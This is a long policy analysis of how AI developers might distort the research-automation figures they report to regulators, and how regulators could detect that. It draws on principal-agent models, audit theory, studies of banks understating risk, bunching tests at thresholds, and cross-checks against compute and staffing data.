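Quoting different figures to different people becomes misleading when the developer knows that an audience will mistake one measure for another. An investor might read 45x as the speed of research, and a regulator might read "less than 2x" as the gain in staff productivity. Either could guard against this by asking for the other figures for the same month. For October 2026, they would have seen both the staff polls' 12x and METR's estimate of about 2x.

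## Working out when a developer will report truthfully

When a developer gains from reporting a high figure but loses by crossing a trigger, the report that serves it best depends on the size of each effect. Economists analyse this choice with a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and wants something different. Here the principal is a regulator that sees only the reported figure, and the agent is a developer that knows the true one. The model assumes the developer cares only about its own gains and losses, so a company that values honesty for its own sake would distort its figures less than the model predicts.

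### The report without a trigger

Suppose the figure is progress acceleration, with a true value of *a* and a reported value of *r*. Each unit of reported acceleration brings the developer a benefit *b*, for example from investors. Distorting the figure costs *c*(*r* − *a*)²/2, so doubling the distortion quadruples the cost. This is plausible because a small distortion may need only a favourable choice of baseline, while a large one needs choices that staff will question. The developer's payoff is:

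payoff = *br* − *c*(*r* − *a*)²/2

Raising the report slightly brings in *b* per unit and adds *c*(*r* − *a*) per unit to the cost of distortion. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives *r* = *a* + *b*/*c*.

For example, if *b* is $100 million and *c* is $1,000 million, the developer exaggerates by 0.1. If its true acceleration is 1.8, it reports 1.9, which brings in an extra $10 million and costs $5 million. Every developer with the same costs and benefits exaggerates by the same amount, so a regulator that knew *b* and *c* could subtract 0.1 to recover the true acceleration, but in practice it would have to guess both.

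### The report with a trigger

Now suppose that any report at or above a trigger *T* brings new safety duties that cost the developer *K*. A developer whose preferred report, *a* + *b*/*c*, is below *T* can ignore the trigger. Any other developer must either make its preferred report and pay *K*, or report just under *T* and avoid *K*.

Rearranging the payoff shows how much the lower report costs:

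payoff = *ba* + *b*²/(2*c*) − (*c*/2)(*r* − *a* − *b*/*c*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it grows with the square of the distance from the preferred report. Dropping to just under *T* therefore costs (*c*/2)(*a* + *b*/*c* − *T*)². The developer will do this if the cost is no more than *K*, which means:

*a* + *b*/*c* − *T* ≤ √(2*K*/*c*)

If the trigger is 2.0 and the duties cost $45 million, the square root is √(90/1,000), or 0.3, so the developer reports just under 2.0 whenever its preferred report is between 2.0 and 2.3. When it does, its true acceleration could be anything from 1.9 to 2.2.

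| True value | Preferred report | Payoff from preferred report | Payoff from just under 2.0 | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.9 | $185m | $180m | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | $150m | $195m | Just under 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | $160m | $200m | Just under 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 2.2 | $170m | $195m | Just under 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 2.3 | $180m | $180m | Just under 2.0 (a tie) |
| 2.3 | 2.4 | $190m | $155m | 2.4 |

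The same incentives make the developer at 1.9 overstate its acceleration and the developer at 2.2 understate it. The developer at 2.3 overstates again, because reporting a figure below the trigger would take too large a distortion. No developer reports a figure from 2.0 up to 2.3, and a regulator with enough reports could look for the resulting cluster below the trigger.

If true values were spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.2, two thirds of the developers reporting just under 2.0 would have a true value above it. But a regulator can't apply that fraction to a single company. An honest developer at 1.97 would also report just under 2.0, so one such report is weak evidence of distortion.

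Changing the costs and benefits moves the range of true values that end up hidden:

- **Heavier duties** hide more. If *K* rises fourfold to $180 million, every true value from 1.9 to 2.5 appears as just under 2.0.
- **Confidential reporting** removes the publicity benefit. If *b* falls to zero, nobody exaggerates, but the hidden range becomes 2.0 to 2.3, so a developer at 2.25 that would have reported 2.35 in public now reports just under 2.0.
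- **Strong demand for high figures** can work in the regulator's favour. If *b* is $300 million, the hidden range is 1.7 to 2.0, and every developer truly above the trigger reports a figure above it.
- **Tighter definitions** make distortion more expensive. If *c* doubles, the hidden range narrows to between 1.95 and about 2.16.

The model also assumes that the developer knows its true figure exactly. If its staff believe only that the figure is between 1.5 and 2.6, nobody could prove a report of 1.9 wrong, so the effective value of *c* is close to zero for any report within that range. A regulator might gain more from narrowing the range, for example by fixing the baseline in advance, than from increasing the penalty for false reports.

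### Adding audits

An audit adds a chance that the developer will have to pay for a false report. Honesty is then the cheaper choice if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a government need not catch every offender if the punishment for those it catches is heavy enough.

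Suppose a developer is above the trigger, and reporting this would delay its next model at a cost of $50 million. Suppose also that hiding it costs nothing and the fine for a false report is $1 million. If an audit takes place after the model has launched, the developer keeps the time it saved. Even if auditors caught every false report, it would pay $1 million to save $50 million, so no audit rate would make truthful reporting cheaper. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million if the chance of detection were 10%, and $2.5 billion if it were 2%.

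An audit before launch is more effective, because a developer that is caught faces the delay as well as the penalty. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed falls to $450 million. A $1 million fine could then be enough, but only if the chance of detection were above 98%.

The chance of detection is lower than the audit rate unless auditors recognise every false report they examine. If a regulator audits one report in five and its auditors recognise half of the false ones they examine, the chance of detection is 10%. A vague definition or real manipulation reduces the share they recognise, and auditing every developer can't make up for that if the auditors have no firm grounds for calling a figure false.

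A developer caught misreporting can lose market value as well as pay a fine. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a scandal that lowered the company's value by 0.05% would cost its shareholders about $480 million. Exposure could therefore deter a large company far more than a small fine does, if the regulator publishes its findings and investors care about them.

Honest developers may also have to pay large penalties when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly condemn 5% of the honest reports they examine. If they audit one report in five, an honest developer has a 1% chance of paying the $500 million penalty, an expected cost of $5 million. Because of this cost, the penalty has to rise to about $556 million to keep honest reporting cheaper than misreporting. A developer near the trigger might also report a higher figure than it believes, to reduce its risk of being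 wrongly penalized.

### Choosing which reports to check

Audits are expensive, so a regulator needs to decide where to use them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, solved this problem for investors and the firms they fund. Only the firm knows how well its project did, unless someone pays to verify the result. Without verification, the repayment has to be a fixed sum, because a firm that could lower its repayment by misreporting would do so. A firm that wants to pay less has to let its result be verified. The best contract under a fixed verification rule therefore requires verification only when the firm reports a low result, much as an ordinary lender investigates only when the borrower defaults.

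For automation figures, the fixed repayment corresponds to the full set of safety duties. A developer that accepts the duties doesn't need an audit, but one that reports a low figure to avoid them has to prove that figure through an audit. This puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the records. It would also force small companies far below the trigger to pay for audits from which the regulator would learn little, unless the rule exempts them by some simpler test, such as their spending on computing power.

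Townsend also found that checking at random can work better than a fixed rule. Random checks keep developers from learning which reports are safe. If the regulator in the earlier example audited only reports between 1.9 and 2.0, a developer at 2.05 could report just under 1.9. Its payoff would be about $179 million, compared with $165 million if it made its preferred report of 2.15 and accepted the duties. Every report below the trigger therefore needs some chance of an audit, although the regulator can make that chance higher close to the trigger.

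This is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that verification reveals the truth without error. An investor's auditor can count a firm's cash, but an auditor of progress acceleration would have the same records as the developer and might still be unable to tell whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.2.

### Making it cheaper to own up

A regulator can also encourage honesty by making its consequences less severe for the developer. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies systems in which people report their own harmful acts to the authorities. Self-reporting saves enforcement resources because the authorities don't have to detect people who come forward. It also replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one, which people who dislike risk will prefer.

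Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of paying $500 million, an expected cost of $50 million. If the regulator charges companies $49 million when they report a violation themselves, the company pays less on average by reporting. Violating the rules still costs almost as much as before, and the regulator can concentrate its audits on companies that reported nothing.

Reporting truthfully costs a developer money mostly because of the safety duties that follow. If a regulator let developers that report promptly keep working while they phase in the duties, and this cut the cost of delay from $50 million to $20 million, the penalty needed to deter misreporting at a 10% chance of detection would fall from $500 million to $200 million. But the duties exist to protect the public, so a regulator can't reduce them as freely as it could reduce a fine. It would do better to cut costs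 that add no protection, such as a long wait for approval after the safeguards are ready.

Begley and colleagues point out that models such as Kaplow and Shavell's overlook how badly an offender may need money when it makes the report. A bank short of capital today may accept a larger penalty next year, when it may have recovered. A developer about to sell shares or racing a rival could make the same calculation. If it valued a dollar of penalty in two years' time at only 50 cents, the $500 million penalty would have to be $1 billion to have the same effect.

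### Watching past offenders more closely

Many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model to explain this in 1988, which *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes. In the model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups according to their record. A firm caught breaking the rules joins the strict group and has to comply to get out. The prospect of returning to the lenient group gives it a stronger reason to comply than the fine alone.

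Harrington's approach suits a regulator that can't raise its fines, but in the model some firms break the rules while they are in the lenient group and comply only in the strict one. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result need not hold when the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs, as would normally be the case with AI developers. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory, participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another possible explanation for the original puzzle, arguing that the US Environmental Protection Agency may tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

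If the fine is $1 million and the delay costs $50 million, moving a developer to the strict group would achieve little. Even if auditors caught it every year, its fines would take 50 years to add up to the cost of one honest report. Developers in the strict group would need to face a heavier consequence, such as losing the right to calculate their own figures. Bank regulators can already do something similar in extreme cases, by suspending a bank's internal risk model and making the bank use a standard one that requires more capital.

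### What banks did when they measured their own risk

Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether companies skew figures that regulators use against them. Regulators require riskier banks to hold more capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Since capital is expensive and large banks can calculate much of their risk with their own models, they have a reason to understate that risk.

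Begley and colleagues studied the trading risk of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported its "value-at-risk", a daily loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches (days when the loss exceeds that level) in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky the bank's trades are. The 497 quarterly reports averaged 0.54 breaches, but the quarterly average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

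Breaches were most common when banks had the strongest reason to save capital. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that affected all of them at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, it implies that a bank with capital that low understated its risk by about 20%. The link was strongest in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the reports were least reliable during a financial crisis, when regulators most needed accurate information.

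A rival explanation is that the weakest banks also had the worst models. Begley and colleagues tested this using the penalties regulators impose for breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no extra scrutiny, but after a fifth it must defend its model and usually faces a higher capital requirement. A bank that already expects to pass that limit has less to lose from understating its risk further. Banks with four to eight breaches over three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

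That gap exaggerates the effect of incentives, because a bank with a poor model will tend to have many breaches in both periods. It shrank to about 1.2 breaches when the researchers adjusted for each bank's usual record, market conditions and other factors. The result is also based on only 24 quarterly observations of banks just over the limit. It supports the incentive explanation but doesn't rule out bad models as the cause.

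Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loans. Groups of banks often share a large loan, and each bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. This probability depends only on the borrower, so the estimates should be similar, but banks with less capital reported lower probabilities.

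The earlier working paper, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. The gap was wider for privately held borrowers, which outsiders know less about.

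The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so a fixed difference in optimism or caution between banks can't explain it. Low-capital banks' estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. However, the study compared banks' estimates with one another and didn't test whose were right.

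Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, could check estimates against actual defaults, using German loan records. When Germany introduced new capital rules in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved those models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others whose requirement did not. The 2021 working paper (Behn, Haselmann and Vig) compares the two groups from 2008 to 2012:

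| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks estimated a lower risk of default for the first group of loans, but those loans defaulted more often. To rule out differences between borrowers, Behn and colleagues compared estimates for firms that had a loan of each kind from different banks in the same year. Estimates for the same firm were 22% to 29% lower when they set the capital requirement. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

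The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would have noticed, because those estimates hardly changed when the loans moved to the new rules. Most of the bias came from loans issued after the rules took effect, possibly because loan officers had less reason to record bad news about a borrower. Behn and colleagues wrote that they were not alleging outright fraud. A developer could similarly produce a biased automation figure if its staff looked hard for reasons why an inconvenient estimate was too high but never checked whether a convenient one was too low.

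Some of the German results could have arisen without any bank deliberately understating risk. Borrowers may go to whichever bank's model is most optimistic about them, so the winning bank's risk estimate will tend to be too low. But banks charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which counts against this as a full explanation. They seem to have known about risks that their reports left out.

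### Where the comparison with banks weakens

All three studies needed a lot of data to find a bias. Behn and colleagues had more than 230,000 observations of loans under the new rules, and even the smallest study had nearly 500 quarterly reports. If six AI developers each reported one figure a quarter, a regulator would have 24 figures after a year, and these might not be comparable because they were produced by different methods. A 20% bias that researchers could detect across many banks might not show up in a single developer's reports.

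Later events also reveal a bank's true risk, at least on average, because borrowers default or repay and trading losses either exceed the forecast or don't. But no later event will show whether a developer's progress acceleration in July was 1.9 or 2.2, because that depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI. A regulator could partly solve this problem by asking for forecasts it can score, such as how a model will perform on a fixed set of tests in six months. That would test the developer's judgement about capabilities, but it wouldn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

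The direction of the bias is also harder to predict than it was under the bank rules. Those rules let a bank hold less capital for almost any reduction in its reported risk, however small. A trigger gives developers a reason to report a lower automation figure only if they are near or above it, and investors may reward a higher one. Subtracting a standard correction from every automation figure would therefore be a mistake.

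Bank supervisors had legal powers, years of experience and records from many banks, but they still missed the bias in Germany. Behn and colleagues give some reasons: supervisors had to check hundreds of models, assessed them one at a time, and couldn't see the interest rates. An AI regulator would start with less expertise and might depend on the developer's own researchers to explain the figures. A later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the banks' discretion. An AI regulator may find it hard to keep that distance when most people who understand how to measure research automation are employed by the companies that report it.

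## Looking for figures that cluster just below a threshold

When a duty starts at a certain threshold, some companies that would otherwise have reported a figure slightly above it report one just below. This produces bunching, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of the threshold and a shortage on the other side. Economists have found bunching in headcounts, pollution readings and bank balance sheets.

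### How to measure bunching

In the usual method, the analyst counts how many reports fall in each narrow range of values. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges near the threshold, and extends the curve across them. The curve estimates what the counts would have been with no threshold, so comparing it with the actual counts shows the size of any excess just below the threshold and any gap just above it.

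Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching at "kinks" in the US income tax, where the rate on each further dollar changes. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, extended the method to "notches", where crossing a threshold brings a sudden added burden. A threshold that triggers safety duties is a notch. Just above a notch there is often a range that nobody would choose if they could adjust freely, so researchers can use the number of people still in it to roughly estimate how many can't or don't respond.

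Suppose 770 companies report their progress acceleration, and new duties apply from 2.0 upward. Away from that threshold, the number of companies reporting each value falls in a straight line, by ten for every 0.1 increase.

| Reported value | Expected from the line | Actual reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to just under 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.8 to just under 1.9 | 90 | 95 | +5 |
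| 1.9 to just under 2.0 | 80 | 145 | +65 |
| 2.0 to just under 2.1 | 70 | 20 | −50 |
| 2.1 to just under 2.2 | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| 2.2 to just under 2.3 | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 2.3 to just under 2.4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

There are 70 extra reports below the trigger and 70 missing above it. That the two numbers match suggests that companies moved their figures down. If some had stopped reporting instead, there would be more missing reports than extra ones. But 240 companies reported between 1.8 and 2.0, and the method can't identify which 70 of them belong above the trigger.

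The result also depends on where the analyst draws the curve and how many ranges are left out. McCrary's density test, introduced in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, avoids part of this problem by testing only whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. It estimates the distribution's height just above and just below the threshold, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two heights. A rough version using the two ranges next to the trigger gives ln 20 − ln 145, or −1.98, whereas the slope of the line alone would give −0.13. With counts this size, chance would typically move the result by about 0.24, so a jump this large is almost certainly not random.

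McCrary applied the test to the US House of Representatives and found a suspicious jump at the threshold for winning in roll-call votes, but not in popular elections to the House. Party leaders can count their support before a roll call and act on that count, much as a developer can calculate a figure before deciding how to present it.

### French firms with 49 employees

In the 2000s and early 2010s, French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with its main results coming from about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms with 46 to 49 employees than this pattern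 predicts, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Among firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

Garicano and colleagues concluded that firms were staying small to avoid the duties, costing the economy about 3.4% of GDP. They doubted that misreporting explained much of the pattern, because false statements could bring heavy fines or prison and the state employed 2,190 inspectors. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, as if they were trying to grow without hiring.

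However, firms reported the headcount in the tax records themselves. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated it from social security records, which list every employee's dates of work and hours. They used the tax form's definition of headcount, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

The share of firms that understated their headcount rose from about 50% to 70% as their true size reached 50. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to understate by exactly one, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on, which put their reported headcount at 49. The pattern was still visible in some firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Overstatement showed no similar jumps, which random errors in the payroll data would have produced.

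Firms risked little by understating their headcount on the tax form, because it generally didn't affect their tax and so officials had little reason to check it. Payroll errors, by contrast, could bring heavy fines, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), by the same researchers and a fourth colleague. The declared headcount was also often the only public figure, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but did not jump when actual size reached 50. Firms seem to have avoided the duty to set up a works council by declaring a smaller workforce, even though the law based that duty on a different count.

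Misreporting could also explain some of the evidence that firms really changed their behaviour. A firm that declares 49 employees but has 55 will seem to invest 12% more per worker than it does. But when Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data, they found a fainter break at 50 and similar estimates of the cost, so some firms may really have limited their hiring.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

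From 2001 to 2010, China judged city officials partly on how many "blue-sky days" their cities had, meaning days when an air pollution index was below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested ten years of confidential daily readings from 113 cities for a jump at the cut-off in each city. They used pollutant concentrations instead of the published index because the index formula changes slope at certain values, which can create a jump even when the data are reported honestly.

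For PM10, the fine particles behind most of the days that missed the target, 61 cities (55% of those tested) had significantly more readings just below the cut-off than just above it. Chance alone would flag about 5%. The 61 included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, but not Shanghai. Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at two arbitrary concentrations, where officials gained nothing by reporting a figure just below them, and found almost no jumps.

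Some cities did cut pollution when they were short of blue-sky days, by closing factories or requiring cleaner fuel. This could create a hump below the cut-off but not a sharp edge, because pollution also depends on the wind, and no city could reliably keep it just under a precise level. A sharp edge therefore suggests that the reporting was manipulated. Officials may not have needed to invent numbers, since a daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of data, and a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

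A later study, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated. A jump at a cut-off reveals only manipulation aimed at that cut-off. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and the test would miss the manipulation. It would also miss a counting rule that lowers every figure a developer publishes by 20%.

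### Banks and listed companies in the United States

Until Congress raised the threshold in 2018, the Dodd-Frank Act required annual stress tests of banks with assets above $10 billion for four quarters in a row. These banks had to estimate their losses in a severe downturn and publish the results. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), reported that banks were bunching under $10 billion. According to The MReport, a mortgage trade publication, 77% of the observations near the threshold were below it after the Act, up from 48% before. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion. A consultant interviewed by The MReport thought that banks were delaying crossing the threshold to prepare for the costs, rather than avoiding it permanently.

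Some US disclosure and governance rules apply only to listed companies above a certain public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching below several such thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. According to Columbia Business School, they compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution in the years before each rule. This makes the result less dependent on the choice of curve. A regulator could make the same comparison by collecting automation figures for a year or two before any duty depends on them.

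Firms probably cause much of this bunching by changing what they actually do to stay below the threshold. A bank can lend less, and a company can change its mix of debt and equity, so the size they report may be accurate.

The amount of bunching also helps a regulator estimate how much companies want to avoid a duty. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the distorted sizes of US banks to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules. Their estimate was substantial but well below what banks said the rules cost.

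### Telling a changed report from changed work

The best way to tell whether a company changed its report or its actual work is to compare its figure with a second record that it can't easily alter. If the spike appears only in the company's own figure, as it does at 49 employees in France, the company probably changed the report. If the spike appears in both records, the company probably changed the work.

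Another useful check is to compare people who report their own figures with people whose figures come from someone else. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of a US tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their staff's wages separately, which makes those wages harder to misstate. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the result. A similar check in AI would compare figures that developers calculate alone with figures that an embedded evaluator calculates from the same records.

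The sharp edge that exposed Chinese cities is less useful for some automation figures. A developer can't control its progress acceleration precisely, so a real slowdown would produce a broad hump below the threshold rather than a sharp edge. But a developer can track and adjust AI's share of its code from day to day. Suppose a duty applies once AI writes 90% of the lines merged in a month, and near the end of the month AI has written 82,000 of the 90,000 lines merged so far. If people write 2,100 of the last 10,000 lines, the month ends at 89.9%. Every line is correctly attributed, so the figure is accurate, but the developer has still gamed it. An auditor would have to look at the timing, since AI's share of new code would drop from 91% to 79% in the final days.

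### Too few developers to test

Six developers reporting quarterly would give a regulator only 24 figures a year. If these were spread like the invented companies' figures, about five would fall within 0.1 of the trigger.

If everyone is honest, each of the five has a 53% chance of being below the trigger, so all five will be below it about 4% of the time. Four out of five would be below it too often for that to count as evidence, so a regulator that wants less than a 5% risk of a false alarm has to wait for all five. Even if developers distort their figures as heavily as the companies in the table, all five will be below the trigger only about half the time.

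The test would be even weaker in practice. A developer's figure in June is probably close to its figure in March, so four reports from one company contain much less information than four reports from different companies. Developers may also set their triggers at different levels or define them differently, in which case there is no common threshold to test.

A clean result should not reassure a regulator either. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 density tests using data from 36 published studies. In over 44% of the tests, the data couldn't rule out a 50% jump in density at the cut-off. Most of those studies probably had far more than 24 observations.

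### Signs in one developer's reports

With so few companies, a regulator has to look more closely at each one. Several patterns would justify further questions, but each could have an innocent explanation.

A figure may climb steadily and then stall just below the threshold. Suppose a developer reports 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, followed by 1.95, 1.93, 1.97 and 1.96. The last four are suspicious partly because they are so close together. If the true value had levelled off and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, four measurements would fall within 0.04 of each other less than 1% of the time. But successive reports often share data, so their errors may not be independent, and progress can slow down for ordinary reasons. The stall would be more suspicious if related figures kept rising.

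Changes of definition or baseline are easier to investigate, because the developer can recalculate the same figure both ways. A single change that moves a developer from 2.1 to 1.9 is weak evidence of gaming. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the figure, five changes would all lower it only 1 time in 32, although a single legitimate correction can require several changes at once. Changes also become more common near a trigger for an honest reason, since a developer doesn't have to settle what "extended progress" means while it is far below the trigger. Anthropic's July 2026 revision, for which it published a reason, may be an example.

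Rounding can decide which side of a threshold a figure falls on. The French tax form told firms how to round amounts of money but not headcount, so a firm that averaged 49.75 employees could declare either 49 or 50. An acceleration of 1.97 is 2.0 to the nearest tenth, but 1.9 if the developer drops the last digit. The developer could also describe it as "less than two", as Anthropic's case showed. A developer that has always given a number and switches to "less than two" near the trigger should explain why. The switch is still a weak sign of gaming, because the estimate may be too uncertain to report to a decimal place.

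Task-level ratings are more promising because they provide enough data for a bunching test. Anthropic's automation index drew on about 15,000 tasks. Suppose an index counts a task as led by AI if a person intervened no more than twice, and the developer wants a low score. If the number of tasks normally falls by a fifth with each additional intervention, there might be 500 tasks with one intervention, 400 with two, 320 with three and 256 with four. If the records instead contain 260 with two and 460 with three, about 140 tasks seem to have moved from two interventions to three.

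The auditor could then read a sample of those tasks. If the third intervention is usually a message such as "looks good", staff may be adding pointless approvals, which is real manipulation. If the rater has counted one long message as two, the problem is in the reporting. The cause may also be harmless, such as a company policy that requires three approvals for certain work. The auditor could check this against records from before the index existed. The test requires access to individual tasks, and it can't detect a rater that is too strict at every level.

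The most informative sign is a gap between a developer's private estimate and its published figure, because both describe the same company at the same time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the clearest known example, though a single gap may be innocent. Honest simplification should sometimes make the figure seem higher and sometimes lower, so several gaps that all favor the developer would be harder to excuse. An auditor should also ask for early drafts, including any estimate staff made before they compared it with the trigger.

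Finding several of these signs together adds less evidence of misreporting than it might seem to, because an honest developer whose true figure is 1.95 will also report figures near the trigger, argue about definitions and word its conclusions carefully.

### Models trained just under the legal limit

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the main AI measure that already has thresholds in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes, the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, but the government has since revoked it, according to *Beyond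 Training* (2026).

Real manipulation is clearly possible, because a developer plans its compute in advance and can stop at 9 × 10^24. *Beyond Training* also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it has already trained, or let the finished model do more computing each time it answers. None of the laws that *Beyond Training* reviewed attaches duties to the computing a model does when it answers.

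No developer is known to have deliberately trained a model just under either threshold, and no published study appears to have tested for bunching there. This lack of findings is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the data for a good test don't exist. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial models came without a published compute figure, so researchers must rely on outside estimates. If those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors of that size would blur a sharp spike below the threshold into an ordinary-looking spread across both sides of it.

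Many developers have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above it at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. But the EU's duties began only that August, so these models are little evidence of how developers behave when crossing the threshold brings those duties. The same study forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. That might be enough for a bunching test if developers also disclosed the compute behind models below the threshold, but they have the least reason to disclose it for those models.

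## Testing a claim against compute, staffing and progress data

A bunching test needs dozens of reports, but a cross-check can work on just one. It compares a reported figure with separately collected data that should move with it. If AI really has made a developer's researchers four times as productive, for instance, its agents should be using a lot of computing power and its models should be improving faster. A reader can run the check in four steps:

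1. Work out what the claim implies for some other quantity, and write down a range.
2. Collect data on that quantity from a source that the people behind the claim did not prepare, such as the finance department's records.
3. List the innocent explanations for any mismatch, such as a delay between better research and better models.
4. Judge how much more likely the mismatch would be if the claim were wrong than if it were right, and ask for whatever record would best settle the matter.

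Writing down the range first is important because a reader who starts with the data can usually find some assumption that makes the claim fit. A low reported figure needs explaining if the company's agents are very busy, just as a high one does if they are idle.

### Precedents in accounting and national statistics

Auditors use the same logic to look for fraud. A company can invent sales more easily than it can invent shops or staff, so revenue that grows much faster than both is suspicious. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) compared companies that had committed accounting fraud with competitors that had not. Revenue outgrew nonfinancial measures, such as floor space and number of outlets, by an average of about 30 percentage points at the fraudulent companies and about 11 points at the competitors. One of the fraudulent companies, Del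 Global Technologies, reported 25% more revenue while its workforce shrank by 6% and its dealer network by 38%.

Since the competitors had a gap too, a mismatch alone is weak evidence that a claim is false. Suppose a check flags 60% of false figures and 20% of true ones, and 5% of all figures are false. Out of 1,000 figures, it would flag 30 false ones and 190 true ones, so only about 14% of the flagged figures would be false. A flag therefore justifies asking for more records but not accusing anyone.

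Governments also report on their own performance. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared the official growth of 184 countries with satellite measurements of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. The overstatement appeared only after countries had become too rich for cheap loans from the World Bank. Before then, looking poor helped them qualify for the loans. A developer near a trigger has a similar reason to understate its progress.

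Checking reported growth against satellite data on night lights works because governments don't control the satellites. For an AI developer, the closest equivalents to that data are probably its data centres' electricity use, its chip deliveries and its job advertisements. Martínez also had data on enough countries to estimate the normal relationship between light and growth. A regulator has only a handful of developers to compare, so it has to take the expected relationship from theory.

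### From labour uplift to progress

Greenblatt's formula, on the Redwood Research blog, provides one such relationship. Written out in full, it is:

overall progress = 2/3 × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 + 1/3

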